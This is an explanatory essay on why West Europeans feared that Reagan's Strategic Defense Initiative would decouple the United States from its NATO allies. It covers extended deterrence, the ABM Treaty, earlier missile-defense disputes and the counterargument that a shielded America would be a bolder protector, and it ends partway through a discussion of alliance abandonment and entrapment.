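# European fears that the Strategic Defense Initiative would decouple America from its allies

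## The American guarantee and Reagan's missile-defense program

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research program on defenses against nuclear missiles. President Ronald Reagan announced it in a televised address on 23 March 1983. The press soon nicknamed it "Star Wars", though his proposal was much less definite than that name suggests. The United States had by then been pledged for more than three decades to defend its allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), most of them in Western Europe, and the pledge ultimately rested on American nuclear weapons. Many West Europeans feared that an America safe from attack would no longer share their danger and so would not fight for them. Others thought that a safer America could keep its word at less risk to itself. To judge between these views, one has to know how the pledge worked in 1983, which treaty restricted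 missile defenses at the time, and what Reagan proposed.

### NATO's position in 1983

In *Address on Defense*, Reagan (1983) described deterrence as making sure that anyone who thinks of attacking the United States or its allies concludes that the risks outweigh the gains. Deterring attacks on allies is called extended deterrence, in which a state threatens to use force, including nuclear weapons, to prevent an attack on an ally. The stronger state is the patron, and its promise to defend the ally is the guarantee. Extended deterrence is harder to make believable than deterring an attack on the patron itself. Few people doubt that a country would strike back if its own cities were destroyed, but striking back for an ally could lead to the destruction of the patron's own cities. Both Soviet leaders and people in Bonn or Paris could therefore doubt that the United States would keep its promise.

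NATO therefore relied on coupling, the links that made an attack on a European ally likely to bring in the full forces of the United States. Decoupling means weakening those links, so that an enemy could attack the ally while the United States stayed out.

The alliance needed such links because it doubted that it could stop a Soviet invasion with conventional (non-nuclear) forces alone. Reagan told his viewers that since 1974 the United States had built 11,200 tanks and other armored vehicles, and the Soviet Union 54,000. For artillery and rocket launchers the figures were 950 and more than 13,000, and for attack submarines 27 and 61. The Soviet Union had also built twice as many tactical combat aircraft. These figures supported his request to Congress for money, but they do not measure the balance of forces in Germany. They cover each superpower's total production, wherever the weapons went,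 and omit everything the European allies built for themselves. Still, NATO's own planners assumed that the Soviets had superior numbers on the ground, and Reagan added that the old Western advantage in quality was disappearing.

Roughly 300,000 American troops were stationed in Europe, a large share of them in West Germany. They could not have held off a full Soviet attack alone, but they linked the United States to Europe's defense. A Soviet army could not have advanced far into West Germany without killing large numbers of Americans, and a president would then have been at war whether he wanted to be or not.

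Since 1967 NATO had followed a strategy of flexible response, which meant meeting an attack at a suitable level and threatening to escalate, if necessary to nuclear use. This replaced an earlier threat of massive nuclear retaliation against almost any serious attack, which had become hard to believe once the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind. The allies would first fight a conventional attack with conventional forces. If those were losing, NATO could deliberately escalate, up to a limited use of nuclear weapons in or near the battle. The final step was a general nuclear attack on the Soviet Union by American strategic forces, the long-range missiles and bombers that can strike one superpower from the territory or submarines of the other. NATO never announced at what point it would move from one level to the next, so Soviet planners had to consider that even a successful tank offensive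 might lead to a nuclear strike on Moscow.

In the late 1970s many in NATO came to think that this chain had a gap in the middle. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, an accurate mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. By Reagan's count, the Soviet land-based intermediate-range force grew from a little over 800 warheads at the end of 1979 to 1,300 in March 1983. The United States had no land-based missiles of that range, though it had nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe, and Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in five European countries, beginning in late 1983, and to offer negotiations at the same time. Reagan later offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles. Because the new missiles were American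 and could hit Soviet territory from Europe, their supporters expected Moscow to treat a strike by them as a strike by the United States, which would make a nuclear war confined to Europe harder to imagine. So when Reagan spoke about a missile shield, European governments were months away from receiving these missiles despite large protest movements at home, and the main justification for the missiles was that they tied the United States to Europe's defense.

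The American homeland lay open to Soviet attack. In *Cold War*, an extract from the memoirs he wrote after serving as Reagan's secretary of state, Shultz describes Reagan's visit in July 1979 to the command center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, from which the military would track incoming missiles. An aide asked the commanding general what would happen if a large Soviet missile hit within a few hundred yards of the steel doors. "It would blow us away," he answered. The center could track the missile all the way in, but nobody could stop it. Reagan was shaken. For West Europeans, American vulnerability also meant that they and their protector were exposed to the same attack.

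### What the ABM Treaty allowed

The exposure was partly a choice. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which entered into force on 3 October, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Ballistic missile defense means detecting and destroying ballistic missiles or their warheads in flight, and the treaty banned almost all of it against strategic missiles. In Article I each side agreed not to defend its national territory. Article III allowed two exceptions, one site around the capital and one around a field of missile launchers, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to a single site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States built one at Grand Forks, North Dakota, to protect missiles, but soon shut it down. In 1983 the United States had no working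 defense against long-range missiles.

Article V of the ABM Treaty mattered most for what came later. As reproduced in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, it forbids each side to "develop, test, or deploy" systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The list omits research, so both sides took research to be lawful, but nobody had drawn an exact line between research and development. Lawyers in Washington later relied heavily on the phrase "other physical principles" in Agreed Statement D, an attached text that dealt separately with future systems based on such principles, such as lasers.

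The ABM Treaty covered only defenses against strategic missiles, which left room for tactical missile defense against the shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe. But Article IX barred each superpower from transferring its ABM systems to other states or deploying them outside its own territory. The United States therefore could not lawfully place a shield against strategic missiles on allied soil unless the two parties changed the treaty.

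*A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989) gives two reasons why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave their own people undefended. The first is that the technology for an effective defense did not exist, as Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, said publicly in 1967. The second is that defenses led the other side to build more offensive weapons. When the Soviet Union began to install interceptors in the 1960s, the United States responded in part by putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, and both countries ended up facing many more warheads than before. Limiting interceptors removed some of the reason to keep adding missiles. Herbert York had been the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering and had taken part in the ABM debate of the 1960s. The book is openly hostile to SDI, but its account of this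 history is the usual one.

Many allied governments liked the treaty at least as much as its signatories did. The best evidence is British. *Nuclear Divergence between Britain and the United States*, a study of declassified papers from both countries, describes a British policy since 1972 of safeguarding the treaty at all costs. In October 1984 the foreign and defense secretaries warned Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher in a joint paper that taking missile defenses much further would damage the treaty and East-West relations, worsen the prospects for arms control in other fields, put more strain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and increase the danger of a new arms race. Britain had a national interest in the treaty too, because it kept Soviet defenses thin enough for the small British and French nuclear forces to penetrate. The study reports that other allies pressed Washington to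 stay within the treaty, but it explains their reasoning in far less detail. By ruling out a defense of American territory, the treaty also kept the United States about as exposed as the allies it protected.

### The speech of 23 March 1983

Reagan used most of his address to plead for his defense budget, showing charts and aerial photographs of Soviet-equipped airfields in Cuba and Nicaragua. The missile-defense passage came at the end. Time reported that White House staff called it the "star wars add-on", and the magazine thought it had obscured the real substance of the speech.

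In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) granted that the threat of retaliation had worked for more than three decades but said that he wanted something better. He raised the possibility that free people would not have to rest their security on that threat, and that the United States could destroy strategic missiles "before they reached our own soil or that of our allies". He called on the scientists who had produced nuclear weapons to make them "impotent and obsolete". But he ordered something much smaller, an effort to define a long-term research and development program consistent with the ABM Treaty. He said that success might not come before the end of the century, and that in the meantime the United States would keep its nuclear deterrent and a solid capability for flexible response.

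So the plan included allied soil from the first evening. But Reagan spoke of *strategic* missiles, a term that does not obviously cover the SS-20s and shorter-range weapons that threatened Europe most directly. He also anticipated the allies' worry. He acknowledged that they relied on American offensive power to deter attacks, and assured them that their safety and America's were one and that "no change in technology can or will alter that reality". He gave no reasons to Europeans who suspected that it could.

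*The secret history of Britain's involvement in the Strategic Defense Initiative*, published in The Space Review, states that no allies were consulted beforehand. Lakoff and York add that neither the formal cabinet nor the leaders of Congress considered the decision. According to Shultz, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had encouraged the idea in February, but the timing and some of the sweeping language of the early drafts surprised them. He had also heard that the White House briefed a few foreign leaders on the basis of those drafts. If this second-hand account is true, the briefings may have made matters worse, since the drafts were more extravagant than the speech. Briefing a few leaders was also not the same as consulting them, and Shultz concedes that proper consultation had not been possible at such short notice.

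His account of the reaction is useful because he was on the American side. The promise of a shield appealed to the American public but frightened the allies, who thought at once of a "Fortress America" unwilling to fight the Soviet Union for Europe's sake. He writes that the same image had come first to his own mind. Anglea (2015), in *Reagan, Thatcher, and the Diplomacy of SDI*, finds that decoupling was among the concerns Thatcher shared with other NATO allies.

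### A research program with two possible aims

The program that followed was a collection of research projects without an overall design. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *SDI* (1985), a progress report by the Pentagon office in charge, describes the purpose as giving a future president and Congress, possibly in the early 1990s, the technical knowledge to decide whether to develop and later deploy a missile defense. Ten contractors were preparing rival outlines of a complete system, and the office planned to keep about four of them for the next round. Congress had granted $1.4 billion for fiscal year 1985, out of nearly $1.8 billion requested.

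The common idea was a defense in layers. A ballistic missile rises under power for a few minutes (the boost phase) and releases its warheads, which coast through space and come down on their targets. Planners hoped to attack at each stage, so that later layers would catch some of what earlier ones had missed. The more conventional of the proposed weapons destroyed a warhead by running into it. In June 1984 a ground-launched interceptor did this outside the atmosphere at a closing speed of more than 20,000 miles an hour, in a test series that the Army had begun before SDI existed. The more speculative proposals included lasers in space, particle beams, and electric guns that fired small projectiles at enormous speed. The system also needed satellites to follow the warheads, power supplies in orbit and computers to run the battle, and the SDI office was funding software tools based on artificial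 intelligence for those computers. The office's own progress report naturally dwells on successes, many of which it credits to older programs. It shows that in 1985 nobody could have said what an SDI system would look like, how well it would work or which countries it would cover.

That also left the program's aim open. A missile defense can protect a country's population or the forces it would use to retaliate. Lakoff and York note that Reagan repeatedly said he wanted to protect the population, and that he rejected adding a partial defense to a strong offense. But he had also complained in his speech that Soviet missiles could destroy virtually all American missiles on the ground, a problem that a much more modest defense would reduce. By 1987 the Pentagon's first-phase plan was closer to this modest defense. According to The Space Review, the Joint Chiefs required the system to destroy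 half of the first wave of SS-18s, the heaviest Soviet missiles, and 30 percent of the others.

A missile defense that fails completely to protect cities can still do rather well at protecting missile silos. Suppose that the Soviet Union fires 2,000 warheads, the defense has a one-half chance of stopping each one, and every warhead that gets through destroys its target. If the targets are cities, about 1,000 warheads arrive and the country ceases to function as a society. If the targets are 1,000 missile silos with two warheads aimed at each, a silo survives only when the defense stops both, which happens one time in four. About 250 missiles then remain for retaliation, whereas none would survive without a defense.

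The program's implications for the allies depended mainly on whether it was meant to protect the American population or missile silos. Both the fear of decoupling and the hope of a bolder America assumed a population defense good enough to remove the United States from the danger that Europe lived in. A defense of missile silos would leave American cities as exposed as before, so the allies would still share their vulnerability with the United States. It would also make the retaliatory force behind the guarantee harder to destroy, which an ally might welcome. An ally could still object that the program would wreck the ABM Treaty or push the Soviet Union into building defenses of its own. Participants often confused these objections with the fear of decoupling, which was easy to do while one name covered both aims. Reagan's officials also disagreed about what the program was for. Robert McFarlane,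 then his deputy national security adviser, later told Shultz that he had backed it less because he expected a working defense than because it would get Soviet attention for arms control.

### Chronology, 1983 to 1993

- **March 1983:** Reagan gives his speech on the 23rd. Two days later he orders a study to define the research program.
- **January 1984:** SDI formally becomes a defense program.
- **December 1984:** Thatcher and Reagan agree on four points about SDI at Camp David, the president's country retreat.
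- **October 1985:** The administration's broader reading of the ABM Treaty, which would permit more testing, alarms allied governments.
- **6 December 1985:** Britain signs an agreement to take part in SDI research.
- **October 1986:** At the Reykjavik summit Reagan refuses to confine SDI to the laboratory, and a sweeping arms agreement with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev fails on that point.
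- **Early 1987:** The Pentagon backs a scaled-down first phase without lasers. During a new quarrel over the treaty Shultz promises to consult Congress and the allies before a decision on testing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Will Consult on ‘Star Wars’*.
- **1989:** Under President George H. W. Bush the plan centers on Brilliant Pebbles, a scheme for small interceptors in orbit.
- **1991:** Bush narrows the goal to protection against accidental launches and small attacks.
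- **May 1993:** The Clinton administration renames the program's office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and turns away from weapons in space.

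## Why Europeans thought shared danger held the alliance together

In 1983 a war in Europe could have destroyed the United States as well, and many West Europeans saw this less as a misfortune than as the foundation of the alliance. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense and America's Allies* (1985), a paper from a conservative research institute in Washington, notes that many of them embraced mutual assured destruction, the condition in which either superpower can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They liked it because it came with the principle of shared risk. They seldom wrote the reasoning out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

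1. The Soviet Union could not attack Western Europe and be confident that the war would stay there. It might end in a nuclear exchange that destroyed American cities.
2. The United States therefore had its own survival at stake in Europe, and not only the survival of its friends.
3. A shield over the United States would remove that stake.
4. Soviet leaders would notice, and would expect a weaker American response to an attack on Europe.
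5. Europe would become a place where the superpowers could fight a war without risking their own countries.

The argument required only that Moscow be unsure whether a war in Europe would spread, and flexible response already left it unsure. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told a conference of strategists in 1979 that nobody knew whether a major battle in Europe would escalate to strategic nuclear weapons, and that nobody could know that it would not. Yost (1982), in *Ballistic Missile Defense and the Atlantic Alliance*, reports that West Europeans took comfort from this uncertainty. They wanted a deterrent in which escalation had no visible stopping point between the first shot and full nuclear war.

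Europeans thought this uncertainty gave the United States its own reason to prevent a war in Europe. If a tank battle near Hamburg might end with the destruction of Chicago, a president had to prevent the battle to protect Chicago, so Europeans did not have to rely on his goodwill.

A shield would have to be extraordinarily good to cancel that interest. One that stopped 90% of 2,000 warheads would still let 200 through. SDI was also meant to stop only ballistic missiles. Hughes (1990), in *SDI: A View from Europe*, remarks with some impatience that this did little to calm the allies, although even a perfect SDI would have left thousands of warheads that could arrive by other means. But even a far from perfect shield could matter if a president thought the remaining damage would be bearable. Soviet leaders would then have had to guess how well the shield worked and how well the president thought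 it worked.

This conclusion assumes that the superpowers could fight safely in Europe because both would have shields, though Europeans often left that assumption unstated. If only the United States had a shield, the Soviet Union would still be vulnerable to American missiles, and a war in Europe would remain extremely dangerous for Moscow. Hughes describes the fear that war in Europe might become thinkable if the two superpowers grew less vulnerable *to each other*. Most Europeans assumed that the Soviet Union would copy whatever the United States built.

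### Withdrawal, limited war and lost confidence

"Decoupling" referred to several predictions that do not fit together well. In the simplest, the United States, safe behind its shield, would withdraw its troops, let its guarantee lapse and leave the Europeans to face the Soviet Union alone. This was "Fortress America", an image that had also occurred to Shultz. It expresses an ally's fear that its patron will abandon it in a war.

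A shield might make it safer for the United States to withdraw from Europe, but a president and Congress would still have to want to withdraw and be willing to accept Soviet domination of Western Europe. Europeans could also easily check whether a withdrawal was happening by counting American troops.

Others expected the Americans to stay and fight, but only in Europe. The clearest statement of this possibility comes from Jan Lodal, an American analyst who favored a shield. Yost describes Lodal's 1980 proposal for a light missile defense of the whole United States, able to stop a small attack but not a large one. The United States could then use battlefield nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion with less fear that a few warheads would hit American soil in reply. Lodal admitted that this made it more likely that the superpowers could fight a war "in Europe alone", and he expected Europeans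 to condemn it as decoupling. He still thought it would be good for the alliance, because a safer America would be a more believable protector.

For West Germans, a nuclear war confined to Central Europe was arguably a worse prospect than American withdrawal, because the war would be fought where they lived. This fear is also closer to entrapment, an ally's fear that its patron will drag it into a war, than to abandonment. People who expected Fortress America thought the United States would be too reluctant to fight for Europe, while those who feared a confined war thought it might be too willing to fight there. People called both fears decoupling, although an American plan for early nuclear use in Germany would have refuted the first and confirmed the second.

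Some also argued that Europeans would stop believing in the American guarantee whatever Washington did. Governments that had lost faith in it might build their own nuclear weapons, drift toward neutrality or make terms with Moscow, and the alliance could break up even if the United States never decided to leave it.

The history of the intermediate-range missiles gives this claim some support. NATO wanted them to strengthen coupling, but Yost notes that many Europeans believed the false argument that they were meant to confine a nuclear war to Europe. In December 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap them. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute in Washington, security elites on both sides of the Atlantic then worried that removing the missiles foreshadowed decoupling. Yost expected Europeans to have the same suspicion even about defenses stationed in Europe to protect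 NATO's weapons there. European confidence was evidently fragile, but if nearly every change in American nuclear policy raised the same fear, that fear is poor evidence against SDI in particular.

### Why deterring Moscow was easier than reassuring Bonn

A security guarantee is meant to deter the enemy from attacking and to make the ally feel safe enough to keep relying on it. Denis Healey, British defense secretary in the late 1960s, is credited with expressing the difference in percentages. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) quotes a version in which it "only takes a 5 percent credibility of American retaliation to deter an attack", but 95 percent to reassure the allies. The line is mostly quoted secondhand, and the percentages were never measurements, but simple arithmetic shows why the gap could be that wide.

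Let *p* be the Soviet estimate of the chance that the United States would retaliate. An unanswered conquest of West Germany would bring the Soviet Union a gain *G*, while retaliation would bring it a loss *L*. Attacking looks worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, that is, if *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is twenty times the gain, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5 percent, and any higher *p* deters an attack.

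The West German government faces a different choice. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that the Americans keep their word, *D* its loss if they do not, and *C* its loss under some other arrangement, such as a nuclear force of its own or an accommodation with Moscow. It does better to rely on the promise only if (1 − *q*)*D* is smaller than *C*. If abandonment would be twenty times as bad as the alternative, *q* has to exceed 95 percent.

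The twenties were chosen to reproduce Healey's figures. The ally's calculation leaves out the possibility that a 5 percent chance of retaliation really does deter Moscow, in which case the attack never comes and Bonn never finds out whether America would keep its promise. Bonn would have needed no further reassurance if it had known the Soviet calculation. But it could not know what the Politburo (the Soviet leadership) was thinking, and it also had to allow for accidents, misjudgments and crises in which Soviet leaders thought they had little left to lose.

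If an American shield lowered everyone's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 60 percent to 30, Moscow would still be deterred, by a margin of about six to one, but Bonn would lose half of a confidence that was already too low. The decoupling argument could therefore be wrong about Soviet behavior and still describe real damage to the alliance. As an example of governments' attention to reassurance, Hughes cites Manfred Wörner, the West German defense minister, who pressed the Americans in 1985 and 1986 to discuss defenses against the missiles aimed at Europe. Showing European governments and publics that the United States had not abandoned its commitment seemed more important than whether such defenses would ever work.

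By 2016 Santoro and Glosserman thought that, at least in Asia, deterring the enemy had become harder than reassuring allies, the reverse of Healey's view. They quote a Japanese participant in a strategic discussion who had no doubt that Washington would respond to a North Korean attack. "The problem is I won't care," he said. "I'll be dead." His remark also applies to Europe, because an ally's confidence in American retaliation does little to protect it unless the enemy expects retaliation too and is deterred from attacking.

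### The Sentinel dispute of 1967 and 1968

The argument was about fifteen years old when Reagan gave his speech. In September 1967 Robert McNamara announced that the United States would deploy Sentinel, a light defense of the country against the missiles China was expected to build. NATO had recently created a Nuclear Planning Group, in which defense ministers discussed nuclear policy, and several allies thought McNamara had failed in his duty to consult it. They also had little sympathy for Sentinel's purpose. The British strategist Laurence Martin wrote in a 1969 survey of the dispute, which Yost cites, that Europeans regarded the American fear of China as hysterical and concluded that they were to run the risks of missile defense for no good reason.

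Europeans worried about an arms race, the end of the thaw between East and West, and heavy spending on equipment that probably would not work. But their most common objection, according to Yost, was that Sentinel would encourage a new isolationism, a Fortress America that left Western Europe alone and vulnerable.

The decoupling objection was weak when applied to Sentinel itself. The system could not have stopped a serious Soviet attack, so American cities would have stayed exposed to the one enemy that threatened Europe. Martin's survey shows that people still made the objection because they expected the system to grow. They thought even a defense of missile silos might lead to a limited defense of territory, and so in effect to decoupling, with a greater chance of nuclear war at Europe's expense. This forecast about American politics and budgets could have been right, but it concerned a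 possible later system rather than the one proposed.

Johan Holst, a Norwegian analyst who later became state secretary for foreign affairs, was surprised at how uniformly hostile European opinion was. The critics did not distinguish between possible American deployments. Holst worried about the American guarantee for a different reason. If the Soviet Union built defenses too, American retaliation would do less damage, so the threat to retaliate on an ally's behalf would look less impressive. This would be true even if the United States stayed as exposed as ever. In 1967 people were already using this worry interchangeably with the worry about a less exposed United States.

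The allies' reaction to Sentinel's successor suggests that shared danger was not governments' main concern. In 1969 the Nixon administration turned Sentinel into Safeguard, which was to protect American retaliatory forces and give the country limited protection against accidental or small attacks, including Soviet ones. Anyone who took Fortress America literally should have found this at least as worrying as Sentinel, but the Nuclear Planning Group took relatively little notice. Yost attributes this to the allies' growing acceptance that strategic forces were mainly Washington's business, and to the approach of talks that might limit missile defenses. The lack of a fresh grievance on the scale of McNamara's announcement may also have helped.

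European relief at the ABM Treaty shows the idea of equal exposure more clearly. Yost thinks Europeans valued the treaty above all for steadying East-West relations, but he adds three more specific reasons from the British analyst Ian Smart. The treaty kept the British and French nuclear forces credible. As the United States interpreted it, the treaty did not stop it from passing offensive weapons technology to its allies. And the United States had not made itself less vulnerable to missile attack than its allies. Because this last reason is about equality, an ally who held it could in principle have accepted a shield that also covered Europe.

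### The argument in the 1980s

Yost published his article in the fall of 1982, about six months before Reagan's speech, after extensive interviews in Europe. He predicted that Europeans would deplore an extensive American shield as an attempt to confine any future nuclear war to their continent. He did not share this objection and found the strategic case for such a shield compelling. His forecast shows that the fear of decoupling owed little to lasers, space stations or Reagan personally, since the Europeans he had interviewed were reacting to much more modest American plans.

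Reagan's speech made the old argument more urgent. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy, was one of its most forceful advocates. According to Hughes, he warned that Europe should wake up because the United States was gradually decoupling from it, and that no defense beyond what the ABM Treaty allowed would be in Europe's interest. The word "gradually" suggests that decoupling was already under way and that SDI would speed it up.

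Freedman recognized the weaknesses of the strategy he was defending. Hughes also quotes his remark that deterrence was an emperor who might have no clothes but was still emperor. This view is consistent, because a threat that looks doubtful may still keep the peace as long as the state that makes it does not disown it in public. Reagan had come close to doing so when he told the world that he wanted something better than retaliation.

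By early 1985 the European complaint had begun to change. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Bargaining chip or stumbling block?*, Europeans first suspected that SDI, if it worked at all, would protect only the United States, and American officials had worked hard to dispel that suspicion. Europeans still believed that defenses on both sides would erode NATO's deterrent and make the British and French forces almost useless. "The other side will surely follow," Thatcher said of any American step beyond research. An American promise to cover Europe as well would therefore leave most of the worry unresolved.

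Even so, the allies did not oppose every part of SDI. *The Strategic Defense Initiative and European Security* (Gantz 1986) records overwhelming support for research, as insurance against Soviet missile defenses, at a March 1985 meeting of British, French, West German and American officials and analysts. Opinions on development and deployment were more divided, and depended partly on whether participants thought Soviet actions followed from American ones. Hughes found a similar distinction in NATO's discussions. The assurance that SDI would "enhance deterrence" helped to hold the allies together, but any suggestion that it would make the United States less vulnerable did not. This was consistent with the belief that American vulnerability protected the allies.

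Scholars disagree about how much the dispute was about missile defense itself. Ball (1991), in the doctoral thesis *European/American relations over the S.D.I*, concludes that the main cause was a disagreement over what made a nuclear strategy credible, which the alliance avoided confronting by bargaining over the terms of research. Hiebert puts more weight on presentation, arguing that Reagan might have won broader European support if he had introduced SDI as an adjustment to NATO's strategy rather than a radical departure from it. Better presentation could certainly have spared some governments embarrassment. But if Europeans thought that America's own exposure to attack made its guarantee believable, better presentation would only have postponed the dispute until someone proposed to build the system.

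### Does a patron have to share the danger?

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the United States would fight for Europeans because an attack on them endangered Americans. A state can also defend an ally because it values the ally's trade, ports, factories or form of government, or because it wants to avoid the consequences of letting an enemy take the ally over.

The European view cannot explain why the United States guaranteed Europe's defense in the first place, because the guarantee came before the shared nuclear danger. The United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, months before the first Soviet atomic test and years before a Soviet missile could reach American soil. It had also entered wars in Europe in 1917 and 1941, when no European enemy could have devastated its cities.

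American soldiers in Europe gave the allies another reason to believe that the United States would defend them. The political scientist Joseph Nye, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, recalled doubts about whether the United States would risk New York for West Berlin, an isolated enclave deep inside East Germany. He thinks the American threat to retaliate worked partly because American troops were stationed there, though nobody can prove why an attack did not happen. A shield over the United States would have left this link between America and its allies in place.

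Recent events also suggest that sharing the danger is not enough to make a guarantee trustworthy. In 2026 the United States still has no defense that could stop a large Russian missile attack, so it shares the danger with Europe much as it did in 1983. Yet *NATO 3.0* (2026), from the British defense institute RUSI, describes an administration that will not rule out taking Greenland from a NATO ally by force. It also describes American officials who are shifting conventional defense onto the allies but are eager to reassure them that the nuclear guarantee stands. Since America has not escaped the danger, the more obvious reason Europeans need this reassurance is that they doubt whether Washington values them.

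A European of the 1980s could have accepted most of this and still preferred that Americans remain exposed to attack. Valuing an ally may be reason enough to send troops and money, but the guarantee required a president to risk the destruction of his own country. *Extended Deterrence*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, observes that other states will be sure a country would take such a risk only for interests that are literally vital, meaning matters of national or cultural existence. Western Europe was very important to the United States, but Americans could have survived its loss. The prospect that a European war would reach their own cities brought the defense of Europe closer to being a vital interest in this sense.

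A commitment based on how much Americans valued their allies would also be easier to withdraw than one based on shared danger. A president could decide that West Germany was not worth defending, or voters could elect one who already thought so, but no president could take the United States out of range of Soviet missiles by changing his mind. The United States had entered both world wars in their third year, and West Germans in 1983 did not expect a nuclear war to last that long. Some Americans today argue for the change of heart that Europeans feared. Defense Priorities, a Washington institute that favors a smaller American role abroad, reasons that extended deterrence is less credible when the ally's fate is not vital to its protector, and wants the United States to leave unnecessary commitments of this kind.

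This is a good reply, but the shared danger that gives a president a strong reason to prevent a war in Europe also gives him a strong reason, once war has begun, to keep it away from American cities, if necessary by not launching the missiles he promised to launch. European governments seem to have sensed this problem. Hughes thinks they developed unwritten guidelines for SDI, one of which was the wish for a United States "vulnerable enough for coupling purposes", but not so vulnerable that it began to question its commitments. He does not mention any attempt to work out what level of vulnerability would meet both conditions.

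## The opposite argument, and what decides between the two

Supporters of SDI told the allies that defending American cities would make Europe safer. They agreed with the Europeans that a president might hold back his missiles to save Chicago rather than defend Hamburg, but argued that he would be less likely to hold back if Chicago were better protected.

### A president with less to lose

Flexible response might require an American president to use nuclear weapons first, against an enemy that could destroy his country in reply. Supporters of a shield thought he would be more willing to do this if the country stood to lose a few cities rather than nearly all of them. Soviet leaders could make the same calculation and would be more careful about starting a war, in which case the president would never have to decide.

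Broad (1985), in a New York Times report based on dozens of interviews in Europe, describes the view that the existing guarantee was "a poor promise at best", since no president would order a nuclear strike to defend Bonn or Paris if it meant America's own destruction. Gerald Frost, director of the Institute for European Defence and Strategic Studies in London, told Broad that the promise would become more believable once a shield had reduced the risk to America. Frost's institute had ties to the Heritage Foundation, so the two were not quite independent of each other.

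The Heritage Foundation put the case to the allies at greater length in April 1985. Its paper relies heavily on a story that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told a House subcommittee in 1984. According to Perle, a NATO defense minister reminded his colleagues that they had questioned the American commitment for years. The minister said that an America with a missile defense would be much readier to use nuclear weapons for Europe, because it would not be putting itself at risk. He wanted the Americans to have one "even if it could not protect Europe". The story is a very clear statement of the argument, but it is thin evidence of what allied governments thought, because the minister is anonymous and Perle was defending his own administration's policy.

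The paper also borrows a point from Johan Holst, the Norwegian analyst who had been surprised at Europe's uniform hostility to Sentinel. Holst thought a defense of the American population might make it harder for Moscow to blackmail Washington with an "exemplary" attack, a strike on one or two targets to show that worse could follow. Even a light defense might be enough, since it would only need to stop a handful of warheads. Moscow would then have to launch a large attack or none, and a large attack would invite full retaliation.

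The Heritage paper cites as a precedent the 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States was almost invulnerable and Europe was not, yet American credibility was "unquestionably firm". But the same paper says the French had been questioning the American commitment ever since Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958. The precedent still has some value, because Levine (1988), in *NATO, the Subjective Alliance*, a study for the RAND Corporation, writes that European doubts about the guarantee had grown since the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union drew level with the United States in strategic weapons. If shared danger had made the guarantee believable, Europeans should have become more confident in those years. But in the 1950s the United States could also have devastated the Soviet Union while suffering comparatively little itself. A shield would have recreated that position only if it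 worked very well and the Soviet Union had none.

Levine calls the European mainstream of the 1980s the "Couplers", because they cared above all about tying American nuclear weapons to Europe's defense. Most of them wanted stronger conventional forces, if only because a president who had to make a nuclear decision in the first days of a war might give up Europe to save the American homeland. Frost and Perle started from the same fear, which was the main premise of the case for a shield, but most Couplers disliked the shield.

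The strengthening argument was made mostly by Americans telling Europeans how they ought to feel, and few prominent Europeans defended it in public. At the Anglo-German Königswinter conference in March 1985, The Spectator (1985) found nobody from either country's political establishment who was prepared to defend SDI seriously. One participant suggested that the initials stood for "Soviet Dream Idea". SDI did have European supporters elsewhere. *Britain and the SDI*, from the free-market Adam Smith Institute, urged Britain to take part wholeheartedly and start its own research.

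### Protecting the missiles instead of the cities

A more modest version of the argument does not depend on defending cities. According to the Heritage paper, even a limited defense of missile silos and command posts would strengthen extended deterrence, because more American missiles would survive a Soviet first strike and Soviet planners could not be sure which ones. Some administration officials also thought an imperfect defense worthwhile for this reason, according to Broad.

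The benefit to Bonn is indirect. If NATO were losing a war in Germany, Soviet leaders who expected the Americans to use nuclear weapons soon might be tempted to destroy the American land-based missiles first. If they succeeded, the president would lose the accurate weapons he could have used for a limited strike on military targets. His remaining missiles, mostly on submarines, would be better suited to destroying cities, and if he used them for that he could expect to lose American cities in return. If many silos survived, he could still threaten a limited strike, which he might actually carry out.

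Defending missile silos would be a real but modest gain for an ally, because submarines already made it practically certain that the United States could retaliate. Europeans doubted that it would be willing to, and silo defenses would not remove a president's reason to hesitate, since American cities would still be exposed.

It was also uncertain whether a defense of missiles would stay that modest. Fred Hoffman, the American strategist who directed the 1983 study *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "defenses do not come in neat packages" labeled for military targets or for civilians. Warheads aimed at a base also kill people who live near it, so defending the base saves some of them. Hoffman meant this as a recommendation, and the Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* quotes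 him with approval. But a European who remembered the Sentinel dispute could take it as confirmation that a defense of silos was the beginning of a defense of cities.

### The price of a bolder protector

Even if the supporters were right that a shield would have made the United States bolder, its allies might not have welcomed it. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) examines the choice that every ally faces between supporting its partner and holding back. Firm support makes the partner less likely to desert the ally, but it may also make the partner more intransigent and pull the ally into the partner's quarrels. Holding back has the opposite effects. Snyder credits the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum with first describing the two fears as abandonment and entrapment. NATO in the early 1980s is one of Snyder's main cases.

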